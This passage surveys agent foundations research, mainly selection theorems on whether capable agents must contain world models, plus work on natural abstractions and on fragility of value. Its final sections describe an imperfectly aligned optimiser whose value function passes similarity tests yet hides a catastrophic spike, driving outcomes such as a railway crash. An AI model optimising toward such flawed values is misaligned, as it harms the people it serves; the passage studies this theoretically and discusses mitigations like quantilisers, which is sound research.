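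The philosopher Imran Thobani makes a broader criticism in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (2024). He argues that this principle and the Good Regulator Theorem both define "internal model" so loosely that systems without one qualify, and that a real model has to make predictions that represent variables in its target. The constant regulator is evidence for his claim about the Good Regulator Theorem. The greenhouse clock is a better candidate for a real model because its state stays in step with the day, but only the feedback condition ensures this. An agent that keeps watching its surroundings while things go well doesn't satisfy that condition, so the Internal Model Principle doesn't apply to it.

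### Causal world models

Ku's two explainers cover a stronger result, from Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt's 2024 paper *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. According to Dovetail's *Our Writings*, one is a summary and the other goes through the proof in detail. Richens and Everitt prove that an agent that does nearly as well as possible under a wide range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The closer the agent comes to the best possible score, the more accurate its model must be.

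The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. Suppose carrying an umbrella gains an agent 3 points on a wet day and loses it 1 point on a dry day, and that rain has an unknown probability p. An experimenter announces that they will artificially make a fraction q of all days dry. Rain now has probability (1 − q)p, and carrying the umbrella gains 4(1 − q)p − 1 points on average. If an ideal agent stops carrying the umbrella once q passes 1/2, the average gain must be zero at q = 1/2, so p is 1/2. Repeating this with other interventions reveals how the variables affect one another.

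This is a more convincing sense of "model" than a bare function of S, because the information covers what would happen under changes nobody has made yet. But the agent has to be told about each change, and in the paper's setting its decisions can't affect the causes it is tested on, just as carrying an umbrella can't affect the weather. The theorem also doesn't specify how the agent stores what it knows.

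### From behaviour to structure

Most of these results share that last gap. Harwood says that the Good Regulator Theorem, Wentworth's version and his own are all about behaviour, so a lookup table can satisfy them as well as an agent can.

Ku gave a talk on the alternative, which *Come join Dovetail's agent foundations fellowship talks & discussion* lists as "Thoughts on Structural Selection Theorems". A structural theorem would reach a conclusion about a system's internal mechanism, but it needs some assumption about the system's internals. One candidate is a limit on program length, as in Altair's outline. Researchers could write a reference program for an ideal agent and count the bits of changes needed to turn it into the system they are studying. If few programs of a given length behave like the ideal agent, one that does and is only slightly longer than the reference program may well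 be a modified copy of it. This is still a guess, because two short programs can do the same job by quite different methods.

Harwood's *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* carries out a very small version of this plan. He counts every input and output in the table as an entry. Even with the most efficient code, a table with M entries needs at least M × H bits, where H is the entropy of an entry picked at random. If all the entries differ, this is M log₂ M. A table of 502 different inputs and 502 different outputs has 1,004 entries and needs about 10,011 bits, so a 10,000-bit program that answers all 502 inputs correctly is too short to be such a table.

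Harwood calls this a very weak selection theorem. It rules out a pure table but does not establish that the program computes the intended function. It also allows mixtures, such as a program that finds the last digit of a number and then looks up its square in a ten-row table. Readers thought the line between tables and algorithms somewhat arbitrary, and one argued that it matters much less than which algorithm a program uses. Harwood largely agreed but maintained that a program shorter than the bound must have captured something non-trivial about the function.

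### Are abstractions natural?

Even if capable agents do have world models, people might not be able to recognise the concepts in them. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis offers some hope that they could. It holds that a wide variety of minds will converge on the same abstractions, which are compact summaries that keep the information needed for prediction.

Harwood disagrees in *Abstractions are not Natural*. He argues that two systems share abstractions almost entirely because the systems are alike. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue", and one with unlimited memory has no need to summarise anything. His main example is a thought experiment with two programs that play a game on a 6-by-6 grid of black and white pixels. They have the same view of the grid, the same moves and the same pressure to be short. One scores points for black pixels in the top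 half and white ones in the bottom half. The other scores for a white rim around a black 4-by-4 square. Harwood expects the first to develop the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "rim" and "middle". He says that if the hypothesis applies only to systems with similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems think alike.

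A defender of the hypothesis replied that it requires general-purpose ability, not similar goals or constraints, and that a failure to converge across different goals or constraints would be a standard way to refute it. On this view, each environment has a definite, discrete set of natural abstractions. Narrow systems use only some of them, while highly capable ones need nearly all. People can't see infrared or radio waves, for instance, but both became useful concepts as human abilities grew. A system could in principle do without natural abstractions by simulating everything at the quantum level, but this would take exponential amounts of computation or data. Another reader adapted Harwood's game: if both programs play on the same board, each has to learn the other's categories to predict its moves.

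The pixel players are too narrow to refute this version of the hypothesis. But the reply makes it nearly true by definition, because it describes full generality as requiring nearly all the natural abstractions. To test the hypothesis, researchers would need a measure of generality that doesn't mention abstractions. Altair suggested another way to make it precise: show that small changes in a system's goals change its abstractions only slightly, and that large changes in abstractions require exponentially different goals. Harwood thought this promising and knew of no work on it.

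### Identifying an AI's concepts

Daniel C worked on ontology identification, which means finding the parts of an AI's world model that correspond to things in the world. A single neuron's activation is hard to interpret without knowing how the rest of the network produces and uses it, so Daniel C looks for units that carry enough of this information to be interpreted on their own, and calls them relationally complete. Daniel C starts by assuming that raw sensory inputs are relationally complete. If a function f takes complete units as its input and returns x, then f and x together identify every input that would have produced x, and Daniel C treats that set as the meaning of the pair. Repeating this step produces more abstract units. Harwood accepted the inductive step but questioned the starting assumption, because two people can hear the same speech when only one of them knows the language.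 The method can also require a lot of computation, since finding a unit's meaning may involve running f on every possible input.

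## What have later fellows proved?

Two fellows in the cohort that began in November 2025 proved theorems on Dovetail's central question. Santiago Cifuentes extended a result about what a capable agent must know about its environment, and Winter Cross proved a theorem about the inner workings of policies that keep succeeding as their environment grows. Cross was later first author of a paper on a different subject, the danger of optimising for slightly wrong goals.

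### Reading an environment off an agent's choices

Cifuentes started from a theorem by Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that anyone who can give a sufficiently general agent enough goals can work out how its environment behaves. The environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and an action taken in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent sees the current state, takes a goal as input and never randomises. It counts as general if, for every goal up to some level of complexity, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, where δ = 0 for a perfect agent.

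In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals. Suppose that pushing a sticky door opens it with unknown probability p, and that the door always swings shut again. The agent can aim to push the door 20 times and have it open at most k times, or more than k times. Its first action commits it to one of these goals, and nothing it does afterwards changes the odds, so it can only do well by picking the likelier one. A good agent chooses "more than k" when k is small and "at most k" when k is large. A perfect agent switches at the median number of openings, which is always within one of 20p, so the switching point gives an estimate of p. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome recovers all the transition probabilities.

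With n in place of 20 as the measure of how long the goals are, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The error shrinks as n grows, even for an agent with a high failure rate. Richens and colleagues also proved that the method extracts no information from an agent that optimizes only for the next step. They tested a simplified version on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error was still low and fell in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

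### Agents that randomise

The original theorem leaves a loophole, because an agent that sometimes picks its option at random might perform well enough without knowing p. Santiago Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, closed it for agents with δ below 1/2. Above that, an agent can perform well enough by tossing a coin between the two options. It succeeds half the time whatever p is, which is at least half of the best possible chance, and its choices reveal nothing about p.

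His illustrated example uses p = 0.35, n = 20 and δ = 0.2. The last column below, derived from his inequality, gives the smallest probability with which the agent can choose the better option and still meet the standard.

| k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | Better option | Agent must choose it at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.245 | 0.755 | More than k | 70% of the time |
| 6 | 0.417 | 0.583 | More than k | 30% of the time |
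| 7 | 0.601 | 0.399 | At most k | 40% of the time |
| 8 | 0.762 | 0.238 | At most k | 71% of the time |

When k is 5 or less, the agent has to favour "more than k", and when k is 8 or more, it has to favour "at most k". At 6 and 7, the options are so close that it can favour either. Cifuentes takes the largest k at which the agent doesn't favour "at most k" and divides it by n. In his illustration that k is 6, so the estimate is 6/20 = 0.30, though k could have been 5 or 7. A perfect agent would also give 6, because the method picks the value one below the median.

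He proves that the error is at most

√(2p(1 − p)L / n) + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, where L = ln(2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ)).

Here L is 0.98 and the three terms are 0.149, 0.033 and 0.050, so the bound allows an error of about 0.23. That is a weak guarantee for a probability of 0.35, but it is also pessimistic, because the three possible estimates are 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35, all within 0.10 of the true value. With 1,000 pushes the bound falls to about 0.023, but the agent then has to be competent at goals with 2,001 steps. The method also needs the agent's exact probabilities of choosing each option. Someone who could only see its choices would have to ask each question many times to estimate them.

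### Hidden states and simpler goals

Cifuentes next shows that the same bound holds when the agent can't fully see which state it is in. He admits that this looks odd, since it covers environments in which every state looks the same. The bound still holds because these goals require no navigation. An agent that wanders at random will eventually stand in front of the door and push it, as many times as the goal requires, and it will succeed exactly as often as one that walks straight there. Only the first choice matters, and that depends on p.

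He names two features of the set-up that make this possible. First, the goals refer to the true states of the environment, so an agent can achieve a goal without ever finding out that it has. If goals referred to observations instead, an agent in a wholly hidden world could be perfect without knowing any transition probabilities. Second, delay carries no penalty. If speed counted, wandering would no longer be optimal and the theorem might be false. Another difficulty is that the theorem assumes a competent agent but doesn't show how one could arise. In a world where every state looks the same, an agent couldn't learn p from its observations, so it would have to get p some other way.

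His last theorem reduces what the agent has to be good at. In the formal language, a goal such as "at most 6 openings in 20" is a list of every acceptable sequence of openings and failures, and the two options together list all 2^20 (1,048,576) sequences. Cifuentes replaces them with goals with only two alternatives: the door opens r times in a row, or it stays shut s times in a row. Their chances are p^r and (1 − p)^s, so the agent's choice shows which of these is larger.

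With p = 0.35, a perfect agent prefers 8 openings in a row (probability 0.000225) to 20 failures in a row (0.000181), but prefers the 20 failures to 9 openings in a row (0.000079). Those two choices show that p is between 0.346 and 0.365. In general, the error is of order log n / n. The result also holds for imperfect agents if δ is below 1/2, but only for agents that don't randomise.

Cifuentes calls this a clear improvement on the original. It is for imperfect agents, since log n / n shrinks faster than 1/√n, but for perfect agents the original method already had an error of order 1/n, which is slightly better. He also compares the number of two-alternative goals with the much larger number of all goals of the same length, but Richens and colleagues had pointed out that their proof uses only n of those. The advantage is instead that each goal is far simpler to write down. However, the agent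 must correctly rank two events that almost never happen. Training would hardly ever reward it for choosing 8 openings over 20 failures, so a real system could be highly capable and still get this wrong.

### Information without a separate model

None of these theorems shows that the agent has a world model as a distinct part. A table with 21 entries, one for each k from 0 to 20, could list the right first move for every version of the door question. The point at which the entries change from "more than k" to "at most k" gives the same estimate of p, although the table contains no predictions. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan. Covering every transition in their 20-state test environment would take 2,000 such tables. A length limit like Altair's might therefore favour something more compact, but their theorem has no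 such limit.

A related result from Dovetail's leaders and a fellow from the first cohort has the same gap. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) ask how much a policy reveals about its environment if it is optimal for just one goal, maximising some reward over time. If nothing is known in advance about an environment with n states and m actions, the policy reveals exactly n log₂ m bits. For example, ten states and four actions give 20 bits.

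In the proof, a policy is a choice of one of m actions in each of n states, so there are mⁿ policies. For every environment in which one policy is best, swapping the effects of the relevant actions gives another environment in which a different policy is best. By symmetry, each policy is optimal in an equal share of environments, so learning which one is optimal narrows the possibilities by a factor of mⁿ, which is n log₂ m bits of information. Writing the policy down as a table, with one action for each state, takes exactly the same number of bits. The theorem therefore means that the whole table is information about the environment, but Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form in which an agent holds it. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026), another search for selection theorems, cites their paper.

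### Cross's theorem about loops

Cross's theorem, in *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*, does reach a conclusion about structure. It assumes that every policy is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads its input one character at a time and moves from state to state as it reads. Each state has an action attached, and the policy takes the action of the state it stops in. The input string encodes the goal, the starting point and everything that has happened since.

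The environment grows in stages, each containing the last. A policy's performance at each stage is the sum of its chances of success over every pair of starting state and goal. Its robustness is how fast this sum grows as the environment grows. Cross gives each finite lookup table one default action for any input it doesn't list. Since every input includes the starting state and the goal, the table's entries cover only finitely many pairs, and on all the others the table does exactly what its default would do. Its performance can therefore exceed the default's by at most a fixed amount, however large the environment gets.

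Cross gives no worked environment, but a simple example of this reference's own shows the effect. An agent on an n-by-n grid can move only left or down, and each goal is to reach a particular cell. The policy of always moving left succeeds when the goal is in the same row as the start and not to its right. A better policy is to move left to the goal's column and then down to its row, which succeeds whenever the goal is reachable.

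| Policy | Pairs at n = 10 | Pairs at n = 100 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 550 | 505,000 | n³ |
| Table for the 10-by-10 grid, otherwise left | 3,025 | 507,475 | n³ |
| Match the column, then the row | 3,025 | 25,502,500 | n⁴ |

The table is perfect on the small grid, but its advantage over always moving left stays at 2,475 pairs for good.

Cross compares policies in big-O notation, which ignores constant factors. A policy that succeeded twice as often as the best default at every size would therefore rank as equally robust, and the theorem would not apply to it. But the proof supports a stronger statement than the theorem, because a table's advantage over its default is bounded. Any policy whose lead over every default grows without limit can't be a table, even if the lead is only a constant factor.

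If a policy is more robust than every default, it isn't a lookup table, so at least two of its actions must each be the response to infinitely many inputs. An automaton with finitely many states can handle infinitely many inputs only by revisiting states, so it must have loops. Cross concludes that the automaton must contain at least two distinct loops, one for each action.

That last step needs a small correction, because one loop can produce two actions. For example, a two-state automaton that switches state at every character can give "left" after an even number of characters and "down" after an odd number. The proof allows any encoding that gives different inputs different strings, including one where the inputs that require "down" are exactly those with odd length. The automaton would then follow the good rule on the grid with a single loop of two states, unless arrows with different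 labels count as different loops. The proof still shows that the policy has either two loops or one loop through states with different actions. A lookup table has neither once the automaton is in its simplest form.

The free choice of encoding also matters because it affects what an automaton can compute. On the grid, an automaton can check whether two column numbers match if the encoding alternates their digits. If the encoding writes one number after the other, no single finite automaton can compare them on grids of every size. Part of the computation behind a good policy can therefore happen in the encoding, which the theorem doesn't describe.

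The loops show that the policy exploits some pattern across its inputs. Cross writes that this "points vaguely in the direction of agent structure", but it is a long way from what an agent would need. The grid rule, for example, has no plan and makes no predictions. Cross reports that a similar theorem holds for pushdown automata, which add a simple form of unlimited memory, and suggests moving on to Turing machines. Cross also suggests assuming more about the environment, in the hope of proving that a policy must contain something like a world model, a search process or a representation of values.

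### When is unlimited optimisation catastrophic?

In later work, Cross takes the agent's values as given and studies what happens if they are nearly right. According to the argument that human value is fragile, a powerful optimiser with a slightly wrong version of it would produce a worthless world. Cross tries to turn this argument into theorems.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) imagines researchers who train an agent until its value function passes some test of similarity to the human one, then let it optimise the world without limit. As the agent's power grows, the probability of the states it values most approaches 1. The paper calls the agent's value function catastrophic if expected human value then falls to the lowest possible level, whatever the starting point and method of optimisation.

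Their simplest example is a railway junction with two switches. People give the four settings the values 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, the last being a crash. The agent agrees on the first three but gives the crash a value of 1. One standard model of optimisation weights each state by e^(kg), where g is the agent's value for it and k is the agent's power. If the four settings start out equally likely, the chance of a crash is 25% at k = 0, 70% at k = 10 and over 99.99% at k = 100.

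When the number of states is finite and people regard none of them as perfect, a catastrophic value function can pass the test if the test permits disagreement on even one state. Twenty switches have 1,048,576 settings, so the researchers would have to rule out an error rate of about one in a million. If people regard some states as perfect, the test can be less strict, because a catastrophic value function has to be wrong about all of those states and at least one more.

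The main result concerns a continuous world, such as the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. An agent's value function passes the test if the probability that it differs from the human one by more than a tolerance α is less than β, over states drawn from some smooth distribution. Cross and colleagues prove that some catastrophic value function always passes, however small α and β are. They construct it by copying the human function and adding a very thin spike at the worst state. Random sampling will almost never hit the spike, but an unlimited optimiser will find it. A guarantee that covered every state would prevent this, since human value would be at least 1 − α wherever the agent's reached 1, but nobody can check every state.

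A third result covers an agent that cares about everything people care about, but in different proportions. For example, a restaurant's agent might value both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, and still sacrifice satisfaction entirely. The agent always ends up with an outcome where it can't improve one attribute without giving up some of another. The worst case is the outcome of this kind that people like least, which is often bad but not the worst possible. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell had already found conditions under which leaving one attribute out of the agent's goal always leads to catastrophe.

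These results all show that a catastrophic value function exists, but they do not show that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the spiked function is not a natural one. Estimating the probability would require an assumption about which value functions training tends to produce. The obvious candidate is a simplicity prior, which gives more weight to functions that a short program can compute.

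Cross explains in *The Probability of an Event under a Simplicity Prior* why this doesn't settle the matter. Program length depends on the machine that runs the program. If a program began with ten zeros, a machine could run the rest of it normally, and for every other program it could output one chosen catastrophic function. This machine could still compute everything an ordinary one can, but a random program would produce the catastrophic function at least 1,023 times in 1,024. If the chosen function were safe instead, the probability of catastrophe would be at most 1 in 1,024. One reader questioned using a simplicity prior at all, because a value function learned from a huge amount of data may be about as complex as the data. The probability of catastrophe depends on facts about real training that the theorems don't include.

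The paper recommends designs that limit optimisation, such as quantilisers, which pick at random from the best few per cent of options instead of taking the very best. In the railway example, if one of the 1,048,576 settings causes a crash but the agent mistakenly ranks it first, a full optimiser always crashes. A quantiliser that picks from the top 1% crashes about once in 10,000 times. That protection depends on bad states being rare among those the agent ranks highly, which the theorems don't guarantee.

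### The other fellows' subjects

The rest of the cohort worked mostly on conceptual questions. Léo Cymbalista, a co-author of the fragility paper, wrote *What is computational mechanics?*, an explainer on the mathematics of finding patterns in sequences of data, and hoped to use that mathematics to define when one random process models another. Margot Stakenborg compared the definitions of "world model" used in machine learning and AI safety. Robert Adragna studied what the natural abstraction hypothesis assumes about the world and whether evidence from existing language models supports it. *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion* also lists a talk by Guillermo Martin on the reward hypothesis, the idea that any goal can be expressed as maximising a sum of rewards.
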